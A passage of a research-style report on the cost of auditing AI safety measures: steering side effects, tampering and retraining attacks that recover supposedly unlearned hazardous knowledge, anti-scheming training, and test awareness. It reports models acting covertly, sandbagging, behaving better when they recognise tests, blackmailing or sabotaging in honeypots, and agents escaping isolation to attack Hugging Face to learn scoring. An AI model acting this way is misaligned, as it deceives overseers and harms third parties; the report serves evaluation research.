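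Prompting did best, ahead of both LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, and steering with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to pick out meaningful directions in a model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled the directions using forum posts that people had already tagged by topic, and chose a separate strength for each direction. Steering then came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, which required 400 answers per direction before any test of side effects.

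### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still make things worse on some inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect separately for each question, using 40 datasets, two models and seven steering strengths. They subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that showed the behaviour, then fitted a line to this difference as the strength increased. The slope is positive if the vector works on that question and negative if it pushes the model the wrong way.

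In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. In some, the questions formed two clusters, and steering shifted the answers as intended in one cluster and in the opposite direction in the other. This was partly due to a superficial feature, the letter attached to the desired answer. For some behaviours the vector worked better when that letter was B, and for others when it was A, even though the training pairs were balanced. A test that put the desired answer mostly under one letter could therefore make a vector look much better or worse than it is.

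*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* traces much of the misbehaviour to a small part of the steering vector, typically 1% to 5% of its squared length. This part lies along directions to which the model reacts strongly and erratically. A developer can remove it and keep most of the vector, but the resulting vector needs its own tests.

The prompt also matters. Tan and colleagues found that vectors which worked well on ordinary prompts usually also worked when the prompt told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for one model and 0.69 for the other. The vectors tended to transfer less well where the two prompts already made the unsteered model behave differently. This is a problem for safety, because developers often steer a model to get behaviour it does not normally show. A developer should at least test with the instructions that the deployed model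 will receive, and each extra set of instructions means running the whole grid of tests again.

Suppose a vector raises the share of honest answers from 60% to 66% on a test of 500 questions, a net gain of 30 answers. It might have made 30 answers honest and none dishonest, or made 80 honest and 50 dishonest. If most of those 50 were about medicine, patients would get a less honest model even though its average score rose.

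Something like this may have happened when Panickssery and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy vector, which represents telling users what they want to hear, and tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average score rose from 0.60 to 0.62. Scores rose in 19 of the 32 categories and fell in eight, including religion (from 0.72 to 0.66) and stereotypes (from 0.73 to 0.68). Many of the categories are small, so some of these falls are probably noise.

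Distinguishing harm from noise takes more questions in each category. A category that makes up a tenth of a 500-question test has 50 questions, but reliably detecting a ten-point drop would take about 78, even if every changed answer got worse.

### Side effects on other behaviours

The usual first check is a test of general knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and concluded that steering had no significant effect. Yet when they subtracted the hallucination vector, as a developer would to reduce made-up facts, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Ten questions per subject are too few to show which subjects accounted for the drop.

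Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early attempt to test the effects of steering more broadly. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 directions related to social bias and politics, each at nine strengths, and sampled ten answers to each question at every setting. At that rate, a 500-question test would take about 1.3 million answers. Anthropic acknowledged that ten samples left the results noisy, but called taking more "computationally prohibitive".

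Anthropic found that steering at moderate strengths did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but other effects were harder to predict. Strengthening a direction associated with discussions of gender bias raised gender bias scores by 10% and age bias scores by 13%. A direction associated with anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by about 22%, compared with 4% for a direction about immigration itself. A direction for considering multiple perspectives reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%. Anthropic concluded that feature steering would need careful evaluation before deployment. In a small comparison, changing the prompt had off-target effects similar to those of steering, so developers who choose prompting still have to test for them.

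*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, compared five steering methods on three main models using 18 datasets. Steering had little effect on reasoning, with an average change below 2%. Social behaviours such as flattery suffered most, with scores falling by up to 76%. Attempts to reduce hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model and method. In one model, reducing implicit bias could make explicit bias worse. A developer who tested only reasoning could therefore have missed the larger side effects.

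The benchmark's summary score for side effects is the square root of the average squared change across datasets. A score of 10% over 16 datasets could mean that every dataset changed by 10 points, or that one changed by 40 and the other 15 did not change. Siu and colleagues also publish the result for each dataset, which a developer needs to tell these cases apart.

For safety, the most worrying side effect is a change in what the model refuses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits not explicitly connected to refusal. Without jailbreaks, steering usually changed the share of harmful requests that a model answered by less than 15 percentage points, but steering one model towards self-awareness raised it from 4% to 42%. With simple jailbreaks, the changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57.

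The widest survey so far is *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026). They made vectors for 67 behaviours, from empathy to caution in changing code, and measured how steering each one affected all the others in three models. They tested each vector on 96 prompts from six kinds of conversation, at five strengths, with four samples per prompt at each strength. This produced 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model, and a judge scored each answer on all 67 behaviours.

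Checking the vectors took between 180 and 210 GPU-hours per model, or roughly three GPU-hours per vector. Judging accounted for more than half of that time. If a vector takes five minutes to make, checking it took over 30 times as long, even though the survey used only one layer per model.

On average, steering one behaviour also significantly changed 22 to 33 others. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Many of these side effects are probably harmless. One pattern, mostly a trade-off between long, helpful answers and short ones, explained about 64% of the variation. There is little reason to worry if a model steered to show more initiative also gives more examples. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

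Even this survey provides little evidence about whether a side effect is worse in some kinds of conversation than in others, because each kind had only 16 prompts. When Ong and colleagues split the data for one model in half and measured how an effect differed between kinds of conversation, the differences in the two halves correlated at just 0.28.

### Cheaper checks and what they could hide

Most of the savings come from searching a wide grid with a few questions about the target behaviour, then testing for side effects only at the few settings that worked. The table compares this approach with the full grid from earlier.

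| Step | Settings | Test sets | Questions per set | Steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 30 | 10 | 500 | 150,000 |
| Staged: find settings that work | 30 | 1 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Staged: look for large side effects | 3 | 10 | 500 | 15,000 |
| Staged: test the chosen setting on new questions | 1 | 10 | 3,900 | 39,000 |

The staged version takes 55,500 steered answers. Its total is about 100,000 when the unsteered model's answers to the same questions are included, compared with 155,000 for the full grid. It can detect a one-point drop at the chosen setting if 5% of answers change, before any correction for running ten tests. The last step uses new questions because the best of 30 settings on a 50-question test will have scored best partly by luck.

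The first step could discard a setting that works slightly less well but does much less damage. Keeping candidates from different layers reduces this risk. Panickssery and colleagues narrowed the search further by choosing the layer at one fixed strength before varying the strength. In the example grid, that would cut 30 combinations to about 11, but they acknowledge that different layers may need different strengths.

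Siu and colleagues added a screen that takes little compute. They discarded any steering setting that changed the model's predictions for the start of its answers to ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. When they steered refusal or hallucination without the screen, side effects often more than doubled. The screen covers only the start of an answer, so it could miss a change that appears later in the answer.

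The developer can make all of these savings and still keep the results for individual questions. The developer should give the steered and unsteered models the same questions, then count how many answers got better and how many got worse in each group of users or topics. Once the models have answered, this takes almost no extra work. Each group that matters needs enough questions of its own, even if that gives it a larger share of the test than it has of real traffic.

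Another shortcut is to predict side effects from the vector itself. Li and colleagues compared each vector with the direction that controls refusal in the model. In five of their six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected a simple jailbreak's success. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in their data, and warn that low similarity is not evidence of safety. Both results could be right, because the studies used mostly different models and Ong and colleagues measured refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts without jailbreaks. Testing refusal directly is safer and takes fairly little computation, since Li and colleagues' benchmark has only about 100 harmful requests. However, even if a model shows no failures on 100 requests, its true failure rate could be up to 3%.

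No measure of similarity can predict every side effect, because similarity is the same in both directions and side effects often aren't. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues used 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model to forecast the side effects of steering. Their method estimates how steering at one layer will change activations at a later layer, then compares that change with the activation patterns that normally accompany each behaviour there. For the 10% of side effects it ranked strongest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

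The forecast assumes that steered activations travel through the model much as ordinary ones do. It does not estimate the size of an effect, and its main results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the researchers could reliably recognise from activations. A developer could use it to decide which tests to run first, but it does not justify skipping a test of refusal, because at least a fifth of even its strongest predictions get the direction of the effect wrong.

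### Whether a reversible measure needs less proof

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if side effects appear, a developer can turn it down or stop adding the vector without retraining the model. It may therefore be reasonable to release a steered model on weaker evidence than a retrained one would need, perhaps to a small share of users at first.

Ong and colleagues found that side effects grew roughly linearly with steering strength while the text stayed coherent, so a developer who has tested two strengths in that range can make a decent guess about one in between. Such guesses fail outside that range. Anthropic, for example, found that general knowledge fell sharply at high strengths.

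It is harder to notice that something has gone wrong. If a service handles a million queries a day and steers 1% of them, it needs three days to collect the 30,000 failure-free answers that would rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000. Someone still has to judge those answers, and any failures reach users. A developer can later correct an irritating change in tone, but cannot withdraw dangerous instructions that a user has already read. Being able to reverse steering is therefore a good reason to accept less proof about style and helpfulness, but it doesn't justify skipping the test of what the model refuses.

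## Unlearning of hazardous knowledge and its audits

Unlike steering, unlearning changes a model's weights to remove dangerous knowledge, so that a jailbreak can't retrieve it. It is hard to confirm that the knowledge is gone, because a model can also fail a question when the knowledge is still there but blocked. Someone could then recover it by removing the block.

### What RMU changes

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-studied method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains a model on hazardous text, such as papers on dangerous viruses, to push the activations at one layer towards a random direction, so that later layers receive noise. It also trains the model on ordinary text from Wikipedia to keep the activations on that text close to their original values.

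Write h for the activations of the model being changed and h₀ for those of the original. Let u be a random direction, chosen once, c the strength of the push, and α the weight given to preserving ordinary behaviour. Training then minimises

loss = ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

An earlier version, CUT, used a direction computed much like a steering vector. The direction was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt calling it a novice in a subject and on a prompt calling it an expert.

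RMU changes weights in only three layers, and the training is short. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) describes a run on 800 passages of 512 tokens, in 200 updates of four passages each. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports 500 updates for two related methods. If a 200-update run uses as much ordinary text as hazardous text, it covers about 0.8 million tokens. A model with seven billion parameters would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in about six minutes.

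Finding settings that work takes longer than a single unlearning run. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that most settings either left the model unaffected or seriously damaged it. The search covered layers 3 to 17 and five training lengths. If it included every layer in that range, there were at least 75 combinations, which would take about a working day of GPU time to run. Each candidate also needs testing.

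### How success was first measured

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. That is far more than the cost of GPU time for an RMU run, although later projects can reuse the questions for free.

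The public questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but safe to publish. To test whether they were a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. With so few withheld questions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

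On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, where guessing would score 25%. The general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark for cases like this, where what a model should forget overlaps with what it should keep.

An unlearned model that scores close to 25% on the WMDP biology questions may be scoring too low for simple ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, so a good test-taker who knew no biology could easily beat that model. The model may be too disrupted by the subject to use such clues, which is different from not knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. One drops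 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions, and the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives.

Researchers can also make the score look better than it should by using the same test to choose settings and to report results. *Beyond Forgetting*, for example, chose the settings of several comparison methods by their results on WMDP and MMLU, the general-knowledge test. As with steering vectors, the final check needs questions that were not used to choose the settings.

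### Rephrased questions and prompt attacks

The audit that takes the least effort is to ask for the same knowledge in a different way. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions recovered some of the information from a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books.

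Later methods hold up better against this kind of test, which makes passing it less informative. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It tests 64 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, made by using eight methods and saving eight versions from each training run, plus one model that other researchers had released. Translating the questions consistently failed to recover the biology knowledge, so a developer who relied on translation would have passed models from which other attacks recovered it.

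Che and colleagues' main experiment used 11 attacks. Five worked through the prompt, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The best prompt attack raised the RMU model's biology score from 26% to 34%, but the model had scored 70% before unlearning. Automated searches for such prompts used up to 25,600 forward passes.

Li and colleagues had also tried an automated search for prompts that would extract hazardous answers, using one question each from biology and cybersecurity. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. The CUT model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one GPU. Li and colleagues read this as a sign of resilience, but Deeb and Roger point out that people later broke RMU with handwritten prompts. Gibberish is also odd behaviour for a model that has simply become a novice.

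### Probes of internal activations

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict the correct answers from the CUT model's activations. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the method had done more than hide the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger object that probes read activations, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. This objection is convincing for RMU, which fills the activations with noise from an early layer onwards. A probe at a later layer would therefore find little even if the weights still held the facts.

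*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares several ways of examining the internals of a model unlearned with RMU. On cybersecurity questions, reading answers directly from the intermediate layers left the score unchanged at 28.6%. Cancelling the directions that unlearning had added to the activations raised it to 39.8%, compared with 44.3% for the original model. On biology questions, the same step raised the score from 28.0% to 61.2%, compared with 64.5% for the original model.

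*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar experiment. Clearing the "junk" from the activations recovered much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge, so RMU apparently also does some deeper damage. Still, a developer who used only probes would have missed most of what the model knew.

### Brief retraining

A stronger audit trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the knowledge returns. Che and colleagues found that they could undo the leading methods within 16 updates. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 passages raised the biology score by more than 25 points. That update used at most 33,000 tokens, or about 2% of the text used for unlearning.

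To rank the methods, Che and colleagues used an unlearning score that rewards forgetting and penalises damage to general ability:

score = (drop in biology − drop in general ability) / (original biology score − 25%)

A perfect method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. The table's last column shows the score recalculated with the biology result after the most effective tampering attack, but with the general ability result from before it.

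| Method | Biology after unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score | Score after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 | −0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 | −0.09 |

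The usual score greatly overstates how well the methods unlearn and ranks them in the wrong order. Erasure of Language Memory scores almost as high as the leading method before the attack but shows no unlearning after it. RMU scores highest after the attack, but its 0.16 is still poor. Tamper Attack Resistance kept the biology score lowest, but its model could barely write fluently.

### Whether retraining recovers knowledge or teaches it

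Training on hazardous biology could teach the model the answers again, in which case a high score afterwards would show only that the model can still learn. Li and colleagues reported that further training on cybersecurity text undid the effect of their method, which they described as relearning.

Deeb and Roger designed an audit to separate the two. They start from a strict definition. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols, with Y as the true answer, θ as the original weights and U as the unlearning process,

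I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with facts that give no help in guessing one another:

1. Divide the facts into five groups of 157.
2. Make the model unlearn all five groups.
3. Retrain it on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth, which the retraining never mentioned.

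They do the same retraining on the original model and compare the results:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Using the original model in this way matters because retraining can also make a model better at taking tests. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, the models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge often rose, perhaps because the models had learned to exploit clues in the questions.

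Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on historical dates, exam subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case where the model's other abilities stayed largely intact, the recovery rate was at least 88%, so most of the knowledge had survived. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that knew nothing would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is still 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

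As a control, Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays and applied the same retraining to a model that had not previously been trained on them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays was at most 31.2%, so the retraining taught it very little.

Some methods do pass the audit. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, roughly what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get. These passes are a good reason to trust the failures on older knowledge. They also mean that tests using freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the model's original training.

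Training on harmless text is another control. Che and colleagues used biology papers chosen because they were not hazardous for their single update. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in the table). A few Wikipedia articles are unlikely to have taught a model specialised virology. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) also uses such "benign relearning", with only one or two passes through the data.

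Together, these controls largely settle the dispute for the methods tested so far by showing that brief retraining mostly uncovers knowledge the model already had. The objection that retraining teaches the knowledge anew still applies when an audit trains at length on the same material it then tests, without a control.

Deeb and Roger's audit takes 12 training runs for each unlearned model, because they try six learning rates on each of two splits of the facts, and another 12 for the original model. The audit also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't easily test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

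Poor recovery after retraining does not prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by making a model forget some invented birthdays while keeping others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the audit still detected the hidden knowledge in this case.

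### Comparison with models retrained from scratch

The strictest test compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. Because training involves chance, the tester needs many models of each kind to see whether the two groups behave alike.

The first large trial of this approach was a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that nearly 1,200 teams took part and that the best entries beat existing methods. The organisers scored entries on a formal measure of forgetting and on how useful the model remained. They also compared versions of the evaluation that used different amounts of compute, and the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable. This suggests that a version that uses less compute is enough to choose between methods,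 though a ranking does not show that the top method makes a model forget well enough.

A rough calculation shows how many models an absolute claim would take. Suppose that about half the models in each group answer a deleted question correctly, and that the tester wants to know the difference between the groups to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of models needed in each group is

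n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 770

Training 770 small image classifiers is feasible. Training 770 large language models is not.

Results for a whole group of deleted examples can also hide a few that the model still retains strongly. When the examples are personal data, each one retained is a privacy failure for someone. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) warns that weak tests of approximate methods create a false sense of privacy.

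### Filtering the text before training

O'Brien and colleagues avoided unlearning by removing hazardous text from the data before training. They first used a list of keywords to flag documents that might be hazardous. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, which cut 8.4% of documents from the main training data. In the other version, they used a small language model to select which flagged documents to keep.

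They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The most compute-intensive filter added 0.83% to the computation. The share of GPU time was probably higher, because the filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. If the same GPUs sustained 300 to 400 trillion operations per second during training, that is 10% to 13% of the time training took. By either measure, filtering adds relatively little only if the developer was going to train a new model anyway, because applying it to an existing model means retraining from scratch.

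On the stricter multiple-choice test, filtering lowered the biology score from 43% to between 34% and 37%. When the models rated each answer separately, the score fell from 36% to between 24% and 27%, close to chance. Average general-knowledge scores hardly changed. The filtered models were trained on very little of the hazardous text and still beat chance on multiple choice, which is more evidence that a real novice would not score 25% on WMDP.

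The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the team ran four attacks on each model, for a total of about 136 GPU-hours per model. By the rule of six operations, that is at most 0.16% of the computation used for training and about a fifth of what the filter used. The audit would take more computation than the filter if the developer also trained an unfiltered model for comparison. Without one, it would be hard to tell which weaknesses came from the missing documents, but training one would double the training computation for a developer who wants only one filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues compared several filtered models with the same unfiltered one, so the comparison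 added a smaller share to their total computation.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 updates is not many in absolute terms. At $3 per GPU-hour, one attack costs about $100, and an attacker who can afford that can probably afford more. The researchers think good training data would be harder to get, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. Filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held when the model was first retrained and then given the passage with the questions. An audit that tested each attack separately would have missed this failure.

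### Whether a cheap audit can screen for a costly one

The table compares the amount of text used in one RMU run with the amount used in each audit. The figure for Deeb and Roger's audit is based on an assumed average of 100 tokens per question.

| Procedure | Training text | Compared with one RMU run |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, 200 updates | 0.8 million tokens | 1 |
| Single-update retraining (Che and colleagues) | 33,000 tokens | 0.04 |
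| Retraining on independent facts, 12 runs (Deeb and Roger) | 4.5 million tokens | 5.5 |
| Four long retraining attacks (O'Brien and colleagues) | 1.2 billion tokens | 1,500 |
| One reference model trained from scratch | 550 billion tokens | 670,000 |
| 770 reference models | 420 trillion tokens | 500 million |

The shortest retraining audit takes seconds of computing and recovers the supposedly removed knowledge for most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tried. It needs less computation than an automated jailbreak search, although the tester must have access to the weights. It makes sense to run this audit early, because if one update brings the knowledge back, the developer knows that the unlearning failed and can skip the longer audits.

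Brief retraining can also help check models whose users will never see the weights. Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not always require complete removal. If nobody can retrain a model, hiding the knowledge well may be enough. But it is hard to know whether some untried prompt will expose it, and retraining gives a cautious estimate of how much a prompt could recover. In 64 of Che and colleagues' 65 models, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and retraining matched or beat it in 60 of the 65 models.

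The 11 attacks also overlapped a great deal. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in their success, so a few well-chosen attacks could replace most of the set. The 65 models are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because all of them came from Llama 3 8B and most were snapshots of the same eight training runs. Success on WMDP also did little to predict how well the same tampering would work on the Institute's own biology questions. A developer concerned with a different kind of knowledge should repeat the audit with questions on that subject.

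Passing a short audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. Some methods are designed to make retraining slow or difficult, so a model can pass a test with a fixed number of updates without having lost any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and fully recovered the knowledge after trying a wider range of learning rates and training lengths. Developers who tune their methods against a 16-update test will tend to produce models that pass it but fail a test with 1,000 updates. Longer audits are still necessary for a model that passes, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it cannot recall downloaded copies.

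## Training against scheming, and audits of deployed agents

The unlearning audits assume that a model answers quiz questions the same way whether or not it can tell it is being tested. That assumption is much riskier when a developer has trained a model not to deceive people. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes a scheming AI as one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

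### Training models not to act covertly

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to find out how far training can reduce it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports the results of training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with deliberative alignment. In this method, the developer writes a set of principles, in this case mainly a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trains the model to reason through them before it acts.

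Scheming is hard to observe, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be very different from the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction for both.

A few of the remaining failures were serious, and further red-teaming found more misbehaviour. Misbehaviour is probably rarer in ordinary use than the 0.4% rate in testing (one run in 250), because the test environments encourage it, but the tests can't show how much rarer.

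Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that part of the drop in covert actions came from the models recognizing that they were being tested. The models often wrote in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering, that the situation looked like a test of alignment. The researchers also found causal evidence that this evaluation awareness made covert actions less common, and that its absence made them more common.

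### Why more samples do not help

Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. The failure rate that the tester sees is a mixture:

observed rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

The tester wants to know how often the model misbehaves when it is unaware of being tested, since real users are not running tests. Running the same tests ten times as often measures the observed rate more precisely, but the other three quantities remain unknown. The table uses invented shares to show what an observed rate of 0.4% could mean if the model never misbehaves in tests that it recognises.

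| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in the other tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

In the last row, the trained model misbehaves as often as the original o3 did on average (13%), and the training has only taught it to spot tests. This is an extreme case. The original o3 must have recognised some tests too, so 13% probably understates how often it misbehaved when it didn't recognise a test. No number of extra runs would rule out the extreme case.

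One remedy is to discard every run in which the chain of thought mentions a test. If the model recognises 90% of tests, getting 30,000 usable runs requires 300,000 in total. At the average of $1.84 per agent run used earlier, the cost rises from about $55,000 to about $550,000. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, because the tests that look least suspicious could also be the least tempting, and because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

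More realistic tests address the cause more directly. A tester can replay real tasks from users, as in simulated deployment, or build an environment with a believable codebase, email history and set of tools. If one environment takes an engineer two eight-hour days at $100 an hour, building 180 of them costs about $290,000, not counting the cost of running the models. The environments may also need replacing. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are increasingly learning to detect when they are being evaluated, so an environment that seems real to one model may not seem real to its successor.

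Testers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test, then see whether misbehaviour rises. This takes relatively little computation, but outside testers rarely have the necessary access. Because this form of activation steering can also disrupt the model more generally, testers need a control, such as random vectors of the same size, to show that any change comes from reduced test awareness.

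### Training on cases that resemble the test

A model can also do well in a test because its training covered very similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using "honeypots", fictional situations in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In the three honeypots, the agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

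The researchers first generated thousands of similar honeypot scenarios and trained the model on answers that did not misbehave. They then improved the answers by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. These answers were more likely to discuss why an action would be wrong. A third approach replaced the honeypots with data in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

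| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as the row above |

The last two rows show equally good results on the honeypots, but the two methods differed on Kutasov and colleagues' automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The advice data gave the best overall result there, while training on the similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more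 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Training on cases like the test can therefore be worse than doing nothing, because the problem remains and the test no longer detects it. Kutasov and colleagues think such training is reasonable for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak. It is a bad idea when the test is meant to represent a broader problem.

Generating the 3 million tokens of advice data would cost $45 at an assumed $15 per million tokens, and the drafts and rewrites might bring the total to a few hundred dollars. Leaving out one rewriting step pushed misbehaviour back up to 19%, which the team could only learn by training and testing a separate model without it.

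### What a separate test set costs

These results support the rule that the cases used to verify a measure must differ from the training cases in more than wording. For example, a developer who trains a model on blackmail scenarios should test it on situations with other temptations, tools and goals.

The first cost is writing these situations, and the test needs many of them. Kaur's correction for related prompts, described earlier, shows why rerunning the same ones isn't enough. Suppose a test has 180 environments and results within each one have a correlation of 0.1. However often the tester repeats them, the runs count as at most 180 / 0.1 = 1,800 independent ones. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 600. To support a bound of one in 10,000 at the same correlation, the tester would need at least 3,000 environments. At two engineer-days each,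 writing them would cost $4.8 million.

Changing small details of a scenario takes less work and can still be informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. A test that used only the name Claude would have made the model look better behaved.

The second cost is maintaining a separate set of test cases. As with steering and unlearning, the final check needs cases that the developer did not use to choose the method, and the developer has to replace them once their results start to guide further training.

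Publishing a test also shortens its useful life, because descriptions of it end up in later models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with two older models whose initial training predated the publication of the honeypots. This made the models less likely to recognize the test, but it left the researchers without systematic evidence about how the methods work on larger models.

Even a good held-out set covers only the situations somebody thought of. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

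### The bill for reading agents' records

Records of real work avoid some of these problems because nobody has to invent the situations, but someone has to read them. The best available figure for the cost of reading them comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

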